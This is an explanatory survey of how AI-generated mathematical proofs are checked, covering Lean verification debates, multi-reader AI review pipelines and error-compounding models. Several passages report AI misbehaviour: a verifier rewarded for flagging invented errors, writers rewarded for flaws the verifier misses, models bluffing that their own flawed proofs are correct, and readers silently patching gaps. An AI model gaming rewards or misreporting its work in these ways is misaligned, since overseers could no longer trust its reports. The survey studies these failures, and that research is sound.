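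Gwern acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. The George Bergman reviews that Lamport counted are less encouraging, since about two in five of the flawed papers had errors in their conclusions. The sample is small, but it suggests that false results are not rare.

Several selection effects could produce the pattern Gwern describes. Mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have reason to believe, having checked examples or seen a similar theorem, so even a worthless proof will probably have a true conclusion. The theorem's truth is then evidence of the author's judgement in choosing it, but very little evidence about the quality of the proof.

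The stories also come from work that other people cared about, and few authors will have someone spend three years repairing their papers. The blog post *Proofs of false statements* discusses how hard it is to name a false theorem that mathematicians accepted for a long time, but adds that there are no doubt plenty in areas too obscure for anyone to care about. Nobody has counted those theorems. When a theorem turns out to be false as stated, its author often adds an assumption and calls the result a correction. Whether to count such a case as a false theorem or as a true theorem with a flawed proof is partly a matter of convention.

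A single counterexample can expose a false theorem, but if the theorem is true, someone has to find the bad step to discover that its proof is flawed. Unnoticed flaws may therefore be even more likely than known ones to occur in proofs of true theorems.

Sometimes a retraction leaves it unknown whether the theorem is true. One entry in the cryptographer Bernstein's list of retracted theorems is a result from the *Annals of Mathematics* that Semyon Alesker retracted in 2007, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Mathematicians can also share a mistaken intuition. Geometers from Ptolemy to Legendre published proofs that Euclid's parallel postulate follows from his other axioms, but it does not.

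Gwern's pattern may not carry over to AI proofs. People usually set out to prove what they expect to be true, but an AI system working on an open problem may try to prove the statement or refute it. Leech and colleagues report that 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, or 21%, ended in counterexamples. A flawed proof is more likely to have a false conclusion when nobody had a good idea of the answer beforehand.

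### Specification, Regress and Utility

In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton, two of the 1979 paper's three authors, applied its argument to AI mathematics. They raise three objections, which they call Specification, Regress and Utility.

Specification is the problem of whether a formal statement expresses what was intended. Euler's formula illustrates it. The formula states that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. Euler assumed that the solid was in one piece, without holes or cavities. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, V − E + F is 0, and for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, it is 4. Mathematicians argued for about another hundred years before settling on a definition that excludes such cases. An AI system that chose slightly wrong definitions could likewise produce a flawless proof of the wrong theorem.

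This is the most serious of the three objections, and people have already found wrong formal statements. But informal proofs have this problem too. Euler's formula and its early proofs were informal and had the same ambiguity. A formal statement at least has one fixed meaning that readers can examine.

The regress objection is that the checker itself needs checking. A reader of a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton also include the language model, which is a mistake as far as the proof is concerned, because the kernel checks the finished proof term wherever it came from. Their concern about the kernel is better founded, since people found bugs in it in 2026.

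Critics of mechanical checking fear what they call a Single Point of Collapse. In logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so one false lemma in a shared library could let a program accept a proof of anything. Informal mathematics also contains false theorems, and the same rule applies to them. But a person who reaches an absurd conclusion usually stops and looks for the mistake, whereas an automated prover may use the contradiction as a shortcut. Mechanical checking therefore works best if people still notice when a result looks wrong. DeMillo and Lipton go further, asserting that the volume of machine proofs guarantees that most flaws will go undetected, but they give no estimate of how many flaws there are or how many a kernel would miss.

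The Utility objection is that a proof nobody can read is of little use, even if the statement, the kernel and the proof are all perfect. People who raise it value proofs for techniques that others can learn and reuse, and for ideas that lead to better definitions. A bare verdict of "verified" provides neither. That is a good reason to want readable proofs, but it doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, and somebody who needs only the theorem can still use it.

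AI proofs may also be more readable than DeMillo and Lipton suppose. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI models as well.

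### Proofs without readers

All these arguments rely on people reading proofs or using theorems. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) cites an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and concedes that most were ignored and only a tiny fraction came to be understood and believed by any sizable group. So even then the social process covered only a small part of mathematics, and it gives no protection to an AI proof that nobody reads.

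The 1979 argument that a verification deserves no trust because nobody will read it applies even more strongly to a long informal AI proof that nobody reads, because no kernel has checked that proof either. A defender of informal mathematics has to find readers for such proofs or explain why the proofs don't need them.

Two OpenAI results suggest that human readers can help a proof gain acceptance. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The same day, five mathematicians posted a short version that they had checked and rewritten for human readers, and the result soon entered the literature. In August, OpenAI published ten more results, all with Lean proofs. One was a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about certain infinite groups. According to Kallel, its correctness was still in dispute four weeks later, although the statement that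 people needed to inspect was only 223 lines long. Few people are both expert in that subject and fluent in Lean, and OpenAI's records listed the formalization as reviewed by AI agents. Two cases cannot show that human readers caused the different outcomes, since the results may also have differed in difficulty.

DeMillo and Lipton answer that nobody is obliged to read these proofs, and that whoever produces a result must show that it matters. They propose a test based on meetings of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for contributed talks without certifying that the results are correct. A company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem should choose one theorem, submit an abstract and send someone who can explain the proof, defend the definitions and answer questions from the floor. Results that nobody presents in this way can wait. If the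 work is wrong, the company's reputation should suffer as a mathematician's would.

In Number 10's *AI Proof Automation* (2026), a post on his blog, DeMillo directs readers to public logs, lists of corrections and forums where people are auditing AI proofs. He also asks them to send in examples of verification failures. A collection of failures may be useful, but it can't show how often verification succeeds.

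The proposed test is a fair way to decide which results deserve attention, and it would spare mathematicians from sorting through hundreds of papers whenever a company chose to release them. It is much weaker as a way to find flaws. Katz sat through a whole lecture course without noticing the flaw in Wiles's proof, so an audience at a single talk is unlikely to do better with a proof of similar length. The answer also depends on unread results staying unused. An AI system can cite another system's theorem in its next proof whether or not mathematicians have accepted it, so an error could spread through many proofs before it reached an audience.

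## The case that repeated review by people and models is enough

Most AI proofs will never have enough human readers, but AI models can read them too. A referee who has spent weeks on a paper is unlikely to start again, whereas a laboratory can run 64 separate readings of the same proof. Supporters of this approach accept that any single reading may miss a flaw, but argue that enough readings will catch nearly all flaws, so mathematicians can make an informal proof as reliable as they need without formalizing it.

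If each reading independently has an even chance of catching a particular flaw, ten readings will all miss it only about once in a thousand times. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a model around this idea. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reason in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a proof is more likely to be valid if no problems turn up "despite scaled verification efforts".

### Who defends repeated review

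In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) says that in a well-designed system "compute can buy intelligence". Liu, a mathematician at Stanford University, has helped build several systems that write and check proofs in English instead of Lean. Google DeepMind's Aletheia also works in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that they chose this design partly because formal systems could not yet even express the questions of interest on most research frontiers.

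Other mathematicians want people to do the repeated reading. Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, set up a website where anyone can post an AI-generated proof and others can point out gaps, repair them, simplify the argument and eventually certify it. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) hopes that results will gradually acquire "collective mathematical confidence". He has posted AI papers on open problems in group theory without checking every detail himself, to see whether somebody who cares about the problems will check them. The blog post *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (2026) goes much further and calls formal verification of mathematics "pseudoscientific snake oil", although it grants that Lean can catch errors that referees miss.

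Few people who build these systems believe AI review is enough by itself. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. The company's October papers came with a warning that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "The beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). The usual position is therefore that AI readers should do most of the checking and experts the rest.

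### How a review pipeline works

A typical pipeline gives separate copies of a model different jobs:

1. A writer model produces a complete proof, often as a series of lemmas.
2. A reader model receives the problem and the proof, but not the working that led to the proof. It looks for the first step that fails. In a system by Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, the reader returns both the position of the problem and the evidence for it.
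3. The writer repairs the step or starts again.
4. A new reader, with no memory of the earlier round, checks the revised proof.
5. The cycle ends when the proof satisfies an acceptance rule or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

Suppose the writer makes a common student mistake in Euclid's proof and concludes that the number constructed in the proof is itself a new prime. A reader points to 30,031 as a counterexample, the writer corrects the conclusion, and the next reader finds nothing wrong.

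A model can review its own proof, but it needs to do so separately from writing it. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate reader easily found flaws. Feng and colleagues at DeepMind found that a model could recognize flaws it had overlooked once they separated the finished proof from the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

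When several readers disagree, the system needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe three: rejecting a proof when the share of objections passes a threshold, when a single reader objects (pessimistic voting), or only when every reader objects (optimistic voting). Pessimistic voting catches the most flaws but also rejects correct proofs, so it works only with readers that rarely raise false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4% of correct proofs will get past 64 readers.

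### Training readers not to invent errors

DeepSeek's researchers ran into false alarms when they trained their reader, which they call a verifier. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier was rewarded for predicting these scores, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while pointing to an error that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and they made the verifier's reward depend on that judgement. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

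They then trained a writer to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. A writer with a worthless proof could get up to 24% of the full reward by admitting what was wrong with it, but nothing by calling it perfect. This rewards the writer for admitting flaws, but only those the verifier can detect. If the verifier misses a kind of flaw, the training rewards the writer for producing it.

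For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 candidate proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring those that report problems. It then writes a revised proof from each pair, producing 512 new candidates. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 reviews. With this method, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the answers. However, solutions to Olympiad problems usually take only a few pages, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work on proofs that are hundreds of pages long.

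### Declining to answer

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) includes a flowchart of the three verdicts that Aletheia's reader can give. If the reader judges the proof correct, the system returns it. If the reader finds that it needs minor fixes, a reviser model makes them and the reader checks again. If the reader finds a critical flaw, the writer starts over. Aletheia can also give up, which its developers consider one of its most useful features. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in return for more accurate ones, because experts have so little time for checking.

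On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and over 82% of those answers were correct. It also gave no answer to four of the ten First Proof problems. But its reader was not strict enough to replace experts. DeepMind ran an earlier version on 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and mathematicians were able to mark 200 of the approved answers definitively. They found fundamental flaws in 137. Another 50 were correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős had clearly not intended, often a trivial one.

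The system in *QED* (2026) did better on a smaller test. Its reader accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. That is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of 10% or more. AI writers often skip the hardest part of a proof and elaborate the easy steps. To counter this, *QED* requires the writer to label the key original step, and the reader enforces the requirement. Human referees also tend to go straight to the hard part, but they have to find it themselves.

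### Searching for errors and judging them separately

Nie and colleagues found that the share of invalid proofs they could reject, without also rejecting too many valid ones, levelled off as they added votes. They responded with OSVerify, a system that divides the reader's job between two models, on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. The first model proposes possible errors. It examines the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts, always with the full text available. The second receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or substantial. A single confirmed substantial error is enough to reject the proof.

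OSVerify aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. Suppose that one candidate proof in ten is valid. Without a filter, an expert has to read ten proofs to find each valid one. If a filter rejects 90% of the invalid proofs and 5% of the valid ones, the expert reads about two, though nearly half the proofs that pass the filter are still invalid.

Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team examined. OpenAI's internal model had overlooked these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the papers' main conclusions held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of Liu and two colleagues' AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had missed the error, though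 some used newer models than OSVerify did. The developers chose these examples themselves, but the Manin case suggests that how a model reads a proof can matter more than how many times it reads it.

### Reviewing a long proof in pieces

Liu and his colleagues also tried to extend review to longer arguments. Their system Rethlas has one writer and a new reader for each draft, and accepts a proof only if the reader reports no critical errors and no gaps. This is a stricter standard than most journals set, but a mistake still got through. Rethlas requires the writer to quote in full any published theorem it uses. In a proof about algebraic groups, one such theorem was in a copyrighted book, so the writer cited a survey instead. The survey's version left out the part the proof needed.

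Another of their systems, Danus, has several writers working on different parts of a problem. Each submits small results, which a new reader checks one at a time. Accepted results go into a dependency graph, where other writers can use them without rereading their proofs. If a result turns out to be wrong, the system removes it along with everything that depends on it. In a five-day run on a problem in combinatorics, Danus accumulated 3,157 accepted results, and the main theorem needed 499 of them.

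Breaking a proof into small parts makes each reading easier, but it also requires the reader to be right hundreds of times. Liu acknowledges that Danus's reader sometimes accepts false results. He compares the effect of a weak reader to a denial-of-service attack, with false lemmas piling up until they ruin the run. This problem was one reason for developing OSVerify.

### Advantages over formalization

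Supporters argue that review takes fewer resources than formalization, works in more areas of mathematics and produces explanations that people can use. Le Duc and Liberti planned to finish their pipeline with a Lean proof, but in November 2025 they reported that formalization "takes much longer than expected" and warned readers not to treat any of their proofs as correct yet. AI review can take fewer resources. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that small open-source models could match much larger ones on some sets of competition proofs if they read each proof 12 times with a mixture of instructions.

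Informal review can also begin before anyone has translated a field's definitions into Lean. This was a strong argument when Feng and colleagues made it in early 2026, but it has weakened since AI agents began formalizing very large bodies of mathematics. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, replies to supporters of AI review that "If a proof can be formalized, you don't need a judge for it". He thinks AI judges should instead check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. As AI gets better at formalizing, fewer proofs will be checkable only by an informal reader.

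The argument about explanations holds up better, and it resembles DeMillo and Lipton's Utility objection. Trombetti adds that the most valuable thing in a paper may be an argument on page twelve that somebody later uses elsewhere. But informal AI proofs are not always much clearer than formal ones. Trombetti thinks many need what he calls humanization, in which a mathematician might turn fifty pages into five. Liu finds Danus's papers hard to read because they compress steps and use unusual notation. Authors can also publish both a formal proof and an explanation, as Boldt proposes.

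### Detection and independence

Repeated review depends on each reader having a high probability of catching any given flaw. A good average isn't enough, because a reader that catches nine flaws in ten may have almost no chance of catching the tenth. Naik and colleagues describe how AI readers sometimes miss a flaw by repeating the faulty reasoning and approving it, and sometimes by supplying a missing argument themselves without reporting the gap. One of the instructions they tried uses this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

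The readers must also be reasonably independent, so that if one misses a flaw, another has a good chance of catching it. Starting each reader afresh keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing it, but copies of one model have the same training. Naik and colleagues try to vary the readings by combining five runs of a general instruction with seven specialized ones, and they accept a proof if it passes at least eight of the 12 readings. The project behind *10 Problems* grades proofs with a different family of models from the one that wrote them. Even models from different companies may miss the same flaws, because they learn from much of the same mathematical literature.

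## How the chance of a flaw grows with length and novelty

A reader who catches nine flaws in ten may not be reliable enough for a long proof, because longer proofs usually contain more flaws. A short formula combines the reader's catch rate with the number of flaws. Several of its assumptions are false, but dropping them one at a time shows which ones matter.

### The basic formula

Suppose that a proof has n steps, and that each step has the same probability p of being flawed. One reader checks the proof and has probability d of catching any given flaw. A step contains an undetected flaw only if it is flawed and the reader misses the flaw, which has probability p(1 − d). If the steps are independent, the probability that all n of them are free of undetected flaws is 1 − p(1 − d) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one undetected flaw is therefore

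1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

For example, let p = 0.01 and d = 0.9, so that each step has a 0.001 chance of containing an undetected flaw. A proof with 100 steps then has about a 10% chance of having at least one. With 1,000 steps the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. The average number of undetected flaws is n × p(1 − d), or 0.1, 1 and 10 for these lengths. For short proofs this average is almost the same as the chance of a flaw, so doubling the length roughly doubles the risk.

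Without the reader, a proof of only 100 steps would have a 63% chance of containing a flaw, so this reader allows a proof to be ten times as long for the same risk. To keep the risk at 10% for 10,000 steps, a single reader could miss at most about one flaw in 950.

The estimates so far count all flaws equally. The graders for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of AI proof writing, record fatal errors separately from repairable ones. If one flaw in ten were fatal, and the reader caught both kinds equally often, the chance of an undetected fatal flaw would be about 10% in a 1,000-step proof and 63% in a 10,000-step proof. Counting only fatal flaws, a proof could then be ten times as long for the same risk, but the risk would still grow with length.

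A flaw rate per step is also meaningful only for steps of a particular size. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that one line of Lean might correspond to thousands of steps in Metamath. Splitting every step into ten smaller ones multiplies n by ten but does not make the proof riskier, because each smaller step is less likely to be flawed.

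The formula can also be used to estimate the share of flawed steps from the share of flawed papers. If Ralph Boas was right that about half the proofs under review at *Mathematical Reviews* were wrong, and those proofs averaged 100 steps, about 0.7% of the steps contained an undetected flaw. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* also mentions a mathematician, a friend of the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thought that 1% of papers or fewer were seriously flawed, which would mean about 0.01% of steps. Both figures are guesses. At Boas's rate, a 1,000-step proof would almost certainly contain a flaw, while at the friend's rate the chance would be below 10%.

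### Novel steps and tired readers

When the flaw rate p and detection rate d vary from step to step, the chance that the proof is free of undetected flaws is the product of 1 − p(1 − d) over all the steps. Suppose that 50 steps in a 1,000-step proof are novel, that one in 20 of these is flawed, and that the reader catches 60% of those flaws. The other 950 steps have the same rates as before. The chance of an undetected flaw rises from 63% to 86%, and just over half of the undetected flaws are in the novel steps, which make up 5% of the proof.

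This assumes that readers are worse at checking novel steps, but they may be better, since referees often concentrate on the hard part. If the reader caught 98% of the flaws in the novel steps, those steps would be no riskier than the rest. Novelty therefore makes a proof less reliable only if it raises the flaw rate by more than extra attention can offset.

There is some evidence that AI models make more errors in an unfamiliar kind of proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models easy problems in a format close to ordinary reasoning, where a writer can make an assumption and see what follows. The three best models wrote nearly all of these proofs correctly if a lenient checker ignored small slips. Another set of problems was shorter and easier on average, but required proofs in the style David Hilbert described, with only axioms and a single rule of inference. Gemini 3.1's success rate fell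 from 99% to 71%, GPT-5.2's from 98% to 39% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 99% to 14%. Proofs in Hilbert's style are also awkward to write, even for people who know it well, so unfamiliarity was not the only difference.

Fatigue makes the detection rate depend on length. Suppose the reader misses 10% of flaws at the start of a 1,000-step proof and this share rises steadily to 50% by the end. The average number of undetected flaws is then 3 instead of 1, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Over the first 100 steps, the same fatigue raises the chance only from about 10% to 11%. In general, if the miss rate grows steadily from step to step, the average number of undetected flaws includes a term proportional to the square of the proof's length. In the extreme case where the reader checks only the first half of the 1,000 steps and trusts the rest, the chance of an undetected flaw is 99.6%.

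Length may affect AI readers less than human readers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check 300 formal proofs, 53 of which they had corrupted. Length had little effect on the accuracy of the strongest models, but nearly all of the proofs had 150 steps or fewer. The models did have trouble with one family of much longer proofs, some with several hundred steps, but these also contained unusually large formulas, so length may not have been the reason.

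### Authors and subjects that differ

Some authors are more careful than others, which makes the curve flatter. In a simple example, two authors each write half of all proofs. After one reading, the careful author's proofs contain undetected flaws in 0.01% of steps and the careless author's in 0.19%. The average is 0.1%, as in the basic example. At 1,000 steps, the careful author's proofs have a 10% chance of an undetected flaw and the careless author's 85%, so the overall chance is 47% instead of 63%. At 10,000 steps, the overall chance is 82%, because more than a third of the careful author's proofs are still sound.

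A mixture of good and bad authors produces more sound long proofs than the same number of average authors would, whatever the spread of their flaw rates. If q is the rate of undetected flaws per step, the chance that a proof of n steps is sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. This is a convex function of q, meaning its graph curves upwards, so its average over all the authors is at least as large as its value at their average flaw rate.

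The flattening can be large. Suppose that q varies between authors with an exponential distribution whose average is m, so that most authors are better than average and a few are much worse. For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−qn). Averaging over authors gives

∫ (1/m) e^(−q/m) e^(−qn) dq = 1/(1 + mn)

where the integral runs over all positive values of q. With m = 0.001, the chance of an undetected flaw is 9% at 100 steps, 50% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. Even at 100,000 steps, about one proof in a hundred would be sound. In the basic formula, the chance of a sound proof at that length is effectively zero.

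A long run of sound steps is evidence that the author is careful. In the example with two authors, if the first 1,000 steps are sound, the probability that the careful author wrote them rises from 50% to 86%, and the risk of a flaw at the next step falls to about a third of what it was at the start. Referees reason similarly when they give more benefit of the doubt to authors with a good record.

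Differences in difficulty between steps flatten the curve only if some proofs have a larger share of hard steps than others. If every proof had the same mixture of easy and hard steps, the chance of a sound proof would still fall exponentially with length. The curve becomes flatter if the hard steps are concentrated in certain subjects, or if the extra steps in longer proofs are mostly easy. The extra steps in a long calculation may be mostly easy, but a long proof that needs a new idea in every chapter keeps adding hard steps as well.

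### Whether the theorem is true

A proof with an undetected flaw may still have a true conclusion. How likely this is depends on how plausible the theorem was before anyone read the proof. Suppose authors write up 1,000 theorems, of which 900 are true. They repair every flaw the reader finds in the proofs of the true theorems, so all 900 are eventually accepted. Each proof of a false theorem must contain a fatal flaw, which the reader catches 90% of the time, and the author then withdraws the paper. The reader therefore accepts 10 of the 100 false theorems, so 1.1% of the 910 accepted theorems are false.

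This is an application of Bayes' rule. If t is the prior chance that a theorem is true, the chance that an accepted theorem is false is

(1 − t)(1 − d) / (t + (1 − t)(1 − d))

This formula omits length because a reader accepts the false theorem only if they miss the fatal flaw. A longer proof has more places where ordinary flaws can occur, but its length affects the chance of acceptance only if it makes the fatal flaw harder to find.

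The same numbers help explain why flawed proofs so often have true conclusions. If the accepted proofs have 1,000 steps each, about 569 of the 900 proofs of true theorems contain an undetected flaw, as do all 10 proofs of false theorems, so 98% of the flawed proofs have a true conclusion. With 100 steps per proof, only 86 of the proofs of true theorems are flawed, and the share falls to 90%. An undetected flaw is therefore stronger evidence against the theorem when the proof is short. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives an example of a flawed proof of a true result. Isaac Newton gave two arguments for the same answer to a probability problem, one of which was completely wrong, and readers overlooked the error for more than 250 years.

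Accepted proofs are less reliable for open problems where nobody knows which answer to expect. If only half of the 1,000 theorems are true, 9% of the accepted ones are false. AI systems add another risk because a writer model can try again when its proof is rejected. If each proof of a false theorem has a 10% chance of getting past the reader, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will. With up to ten attempts per theorem and half of the theorems true, 39% of the accepted ones are false. An accepted proof is therefore weaker evidence if nobody knows how many rejected versions came before it.

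### The same formula for language models

People had already argued over this kind of formula when debating whether language models could ever produce long correct answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In slides for a talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that such models were "doomed" and that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He called them "doomed" again at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

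LeCun's formula is the basic formula without a reader. It assumes that errors are independent, and LeCun himself called this a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. It also assumes that no later token can undo an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent theoretical version of the argument, states this second assumption explicitly, as the condition that extending two sequences of tokens never brings them closer together.

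Critics mostly dispute the assumption that errors are permanent. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model that reasons at length can write a wrong answer, detect the mistake and correct it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but argues that systems with a verifier may not satisfy the assumptions, a claim researchers can test.

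*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a formula with two error rates instead of one. Most tokens are nearly certain given what comes before them, and a small number of key tokens account for most of the risk of error. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e₁ is the error rate for key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate for the others. The paper argues that k grows more slowly than n. For example, if k is the square root of n and the error rates are 1% for key tokens and 0.001% for the others, the chance of a correct answer is 90% at 100 tokens, 72% at 1,000 and 33% at 10,000. With a uniform error rate of 1%, it would be 37% at 100 tokens and practically zero at the other two lengths.

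The key steps of a proof may not become rarer as the proof gets longer. If each lemma needs one difficult step, a proof with 100 lemmas has 100 key steps and a proof with 200 lemmas has 200. In that case the chance of a sound proof still falls exponentially, though much more slowly than you would expect from the number of lines.

A model can abandon bad ideas before it writes the final version of a proof, which lowers the flaw rate of that version. But if the final version relies on a false lemma, later lines don't make the lemma true. The compounding formula may therefore describe finished proofs better than the process of writing them, as long as p is the flaw rate after the model's corrections.

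Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when the text already contained mistakes of their own. The paper also examined failures on three tests in which models act over many steps, and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures were of this kind, though it acknowledges that judging individual steps was subjective. Once a proof contains one error, further errors don't change whether it is flawed. But because errors cluster in the same proofs, a count of all errors exaggerates how many proofs are flawed.

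### Error rates in real proofs

Data on whole proofs show that errors compound with length but also bunch together, so long proofs are correct more often than they would be if errors were independent. An early system, *NaturalProver* (2022), got 42% of steps right when it had to supply only the next step. If each step of a whole proof independently had that chance of being right, about 1% of five-step proofs would be correct. The actual rates were 48% for proofs with one to four steps and 15.6% for those with five or more.

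For *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check proofs in ordinary language, experts marked 137 proofs that people wrote in user studies. They found 117 wrong steps and 1,038 correct ones, an error rate of about 10% over an average of eight or nine steps per proof. If the errors were independent, about 59% of the proofs would contain at least one. Only 42% did, and those proofs averaged two wrong steps each. Variation in length probably explains part of the difference, since short proofs have fewer chances to go wrong.

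In a more detailed test, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models write proofs in propositional logic, which deals with statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". A program then checked every line. On 200 problems about faulty circuits, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest error rate, 3.9% per line. At that rate, a 100-line proof would have a 2% chance of being free of errors, but 10% of the model's proofs passed a strict check. At Gemini 3.1's higher rate of 5.7%, only 0.3% of 100-line proofs would pass, but 44% of its proofs did.

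These rates are a poor guide to mathematical reliability because they count only slips that a lenient checker could repair or ignore, such as a missing bracket. Claude had the lowest slip rate but was one of the less successful models at finding proofs. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou used the lenient checker, only 14% of Claude's proofs passed, compared with 94% of Gemini 3.1's.

Another of their tests, with 300 harder problems, allows a better comparison because they also estimated how many lines contained genuine logical errors. Dividing the total number of errors by the error rate gives the total number of lines, and hence the average length of each model's proofs. With that length, the simple formula predicts how many proofs should contain no logical error.

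| Model | Logical errors per line | Average lines per proof | Predicted share with no logical error | Observed share with no logical error | Share accepted by the lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 50 | 63% | 81% | 53% |
| Grok-4 | 1.4% | 106 | 23% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.5% | 138 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2% | 171 | 0.4% | 70% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61 | 8% | 47% | 37% |

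The formula is badly wrong for most of these models. Gemini 3.1 made an estimated 1,046 logical errors, an average of more than three per proof, but they were all in 61 of its 300 proofs, which had about 17 errors each. The observed shares may be slightly too high, because the count leaves out lines too garbled to analyse. But even the share of proofs that passed the lenient checker was far above the prediction for every model except GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-5.2's failures were proofs it never wrote because it wrongly judged the problem impossible.

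One reason for the bunching is that some types of problem were much harder than others. The best models solved nearly all the problems that needed only a chain of simple implications. No model solved even 40% of the problems of another type, in which a counting argument is hidden in a large set of small formulas. The hard problems weren't generally longer than the easy ones, so length alone could not have predicted which proofs would fail.

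Failure can also make a proof longer. In the circuit test, a model's median proof was on average about 1.5 times as long as its median correct proof. Some models kept writing when they could not find a proof, and in the test with Hilbert's rules Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an incorrect proof of 2,045 lines. Comparing long and short AI proofs will therefore overstate the effect of length unless the problems are similarly difficult.

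Many of the logical errors were elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred B from "A or B". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each flawed proof by nine of the strongest models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all of these steps and on average rated the errors as trivial or easy. A model can therefore be much more likely to get a given inference wrong in the middle of a difficult proof than in isolation.

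Newer models outperform all the ones in this test and probably have lower error rates. The test problems also differ from research mathematics, since they have no subject matter and a program can check every line. The bunching of errors is more likely to carry over than the error rates, because research problems vary in difficulty at least as much as logic puzzles do.

### Errors in the claims that carry the proof

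In research mathematics, one unsupported claim can ruin an otherwise correct proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the First Proof problems. All eight failed, and each contained at least one essential claim with neither a proof nor a citation.

One of the problems was to determine whether a certain probability distribution from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. The correct answer is no. One of the model's proofs began with the claim that the distribution was equivalent to a simpler one, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question. The rest of the proof followed correctly from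 it, so the error rate per line would have looked very low even though the conclusion was wrong.

Eight proofs by a mid-range model are not much evidence. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose these problems because mathematicians had already reported unsupported claims or invented citations in other models' answers to them. But *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), which studied proofs about algorithms for planning robots' paths, also found that unsupported inferences were the most common error when models had no outside information.

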